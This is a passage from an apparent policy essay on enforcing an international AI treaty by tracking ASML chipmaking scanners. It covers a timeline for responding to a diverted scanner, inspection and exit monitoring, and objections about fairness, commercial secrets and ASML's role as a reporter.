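| Day 7 | No government need know | The recipient state has to explain |
| Day 8 | A visiting engineer may find an empty space, now or weeks later | Inspectors enter the factory and count 11 scanners |
| Day 9 | ASML decides whether to tell the Dutch government | The Dutch government may suspend parts and service |
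| Day 39 | The Dutch government can refuse licences for parts, if it has learned of the move | The panel decides whether the suspension continues |

The day 4 and day 7 deadlines come from MIRI's dispute procedure, which gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it.

If a chipmaker moved a scanner to a new site under present practice, ASML would probably be the first outsider to know, although its public statement about detecting lost connections covered only EUV machines. ASML could refuse to license the software at the new site. The Dutch government would have weaker grounds to act, because the move might not break any Dutch rule unless the original export licence forbade it.

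Under the model clauses, inspectors would establish the facts in about a week. If the owner had only stored the scanner during building work, it could show them the machine and receive a warning for failing to give notice. Without inspectors, the same event could lead to another unresolved accusation like the one about an EUV machine in China.

Finding a hidden scanner would be much harder. Under MIRI's treaty, the executive council must agree unanimously before inspectors search a suspected site, so China could veto a search on its own territory. If the council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could inspect vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

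Monitoring factory exits could make the first step harder. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh large vehicles leaving former missile factories, and X-ray some of them. Keeping inspectors at every chip factory would be expensive, but cameras at the loading doors might be enough to detect crates this large.

How much the loss matters depends on where the scanner goes. At 165 wafers an hour, half the speed of ASML's best immersion machines, one scanner could make nearly 120,000 exposures a month, enough for about 3,000 wafers with 40 exposures each. It could do this only in a factory with all the other chipmaking tools, and such a factory would be very hard to build in secret.

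The owner is more likely to add the scanner to an undeclared line in an existing factory, give it to engineers to copy, or use it for parts. If the owner uses it for parts, suspending service would be a weak response at first, because parts from the missing scanner could keep the other 11 running. The panel would do better to order extra inspections at all the company's factories.

### Objections and possible replies

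**Some of the judges may have a commercial interest.** American officials would sit on the suppliers' committee and, in MIRI's treaty, on the executive council, and their interests are not always separate from the industry's. In December 2025, the US Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to buy $150 million of shares in xLight, a start-up developing another light source for EUV scanners. Silicon Canals notes that the same department was later pressing ASML over export compliance. However, xLight describes itself as ASML's partner.

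A neutral inspectorate could establish the facts, and a panel with members from supplier, recipient and uninvolved states could decide on penalties. MIRI's proposal already requires both the accused state and its accuser to approve the inspectors for a challenge inspection. But joint decisions can end in deadlock, and under clause 6 a suspension would lapse after 30 days unless the panel extended it. This would protect the recipient from a rival that refused to end the suspension, but it would also let a violator recover its supplies if its allies on the panel blocked an extension.

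Remote shutdown would make the objection much stronger. Ansari warns that many states would refuse to let one authority disable AI chips from a distance, and that nobody has worked out in detail how several states could share that power. The same problems would arise with scanners, so the model clauses omit remote shutdown.

**The rules would discriminate.** A treaty that inspected scanners in China but not in the United States would look like a way to protect the leading chipmakers. Maheshwari and Barten's condition of democratic control would have a similar effect, because China could not meet it without changing its political system.

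The most convincing reply is to apply every clause to the supplier states as well. American, Dutch and Japanese factories would register their scanners and admit inspectors whom China had helped to approve. Chipmakers in those countries would dislike this, but without it China would have little reason to believe that the treaty limited anyone else.

**Inspectors would learn commercial secrets.** A competitor could use exposure counts to estimate a factory's output. MIRI's treaty would make this worse because its technical body has to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, so a Korean chipmaker's monthly records would go to two governments with chip industries of their own.

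A scanner protocol would need an exception to that rule. The inspectorate could keep the records and report only its conclusions, such as whether the exposures matched the declared output. If a government disputed a conclusion, inspectors acceptable to both sides could examine the figures at the factory without taking copies.

**ASML would become an inspector.** A recent book alleges that ASML once offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears in China", according to 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*. Whether or not this is true, customers may fear that ASML reports on them.

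The treaty could reduce this fear by limiting ASML's reporting to the records in clause 4 and notices of lost connections, and by giving the customer a copy of both. Service engineers should have no duty to look for violations. ASML reports that local staff resolve about 95 percent of problems with its machines, so many of these engineers live under the government they would be reporting on. MIRI's treaty would protect engineers who chose to report violations by overriding their confidentiality agreements and offering them asylum.

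ASML would also have a reason to overlook violations by a customer that bought many machines. Inspectors would therefore need to audit ASML's records in the Netherlands and compare them with what they found at the factories.
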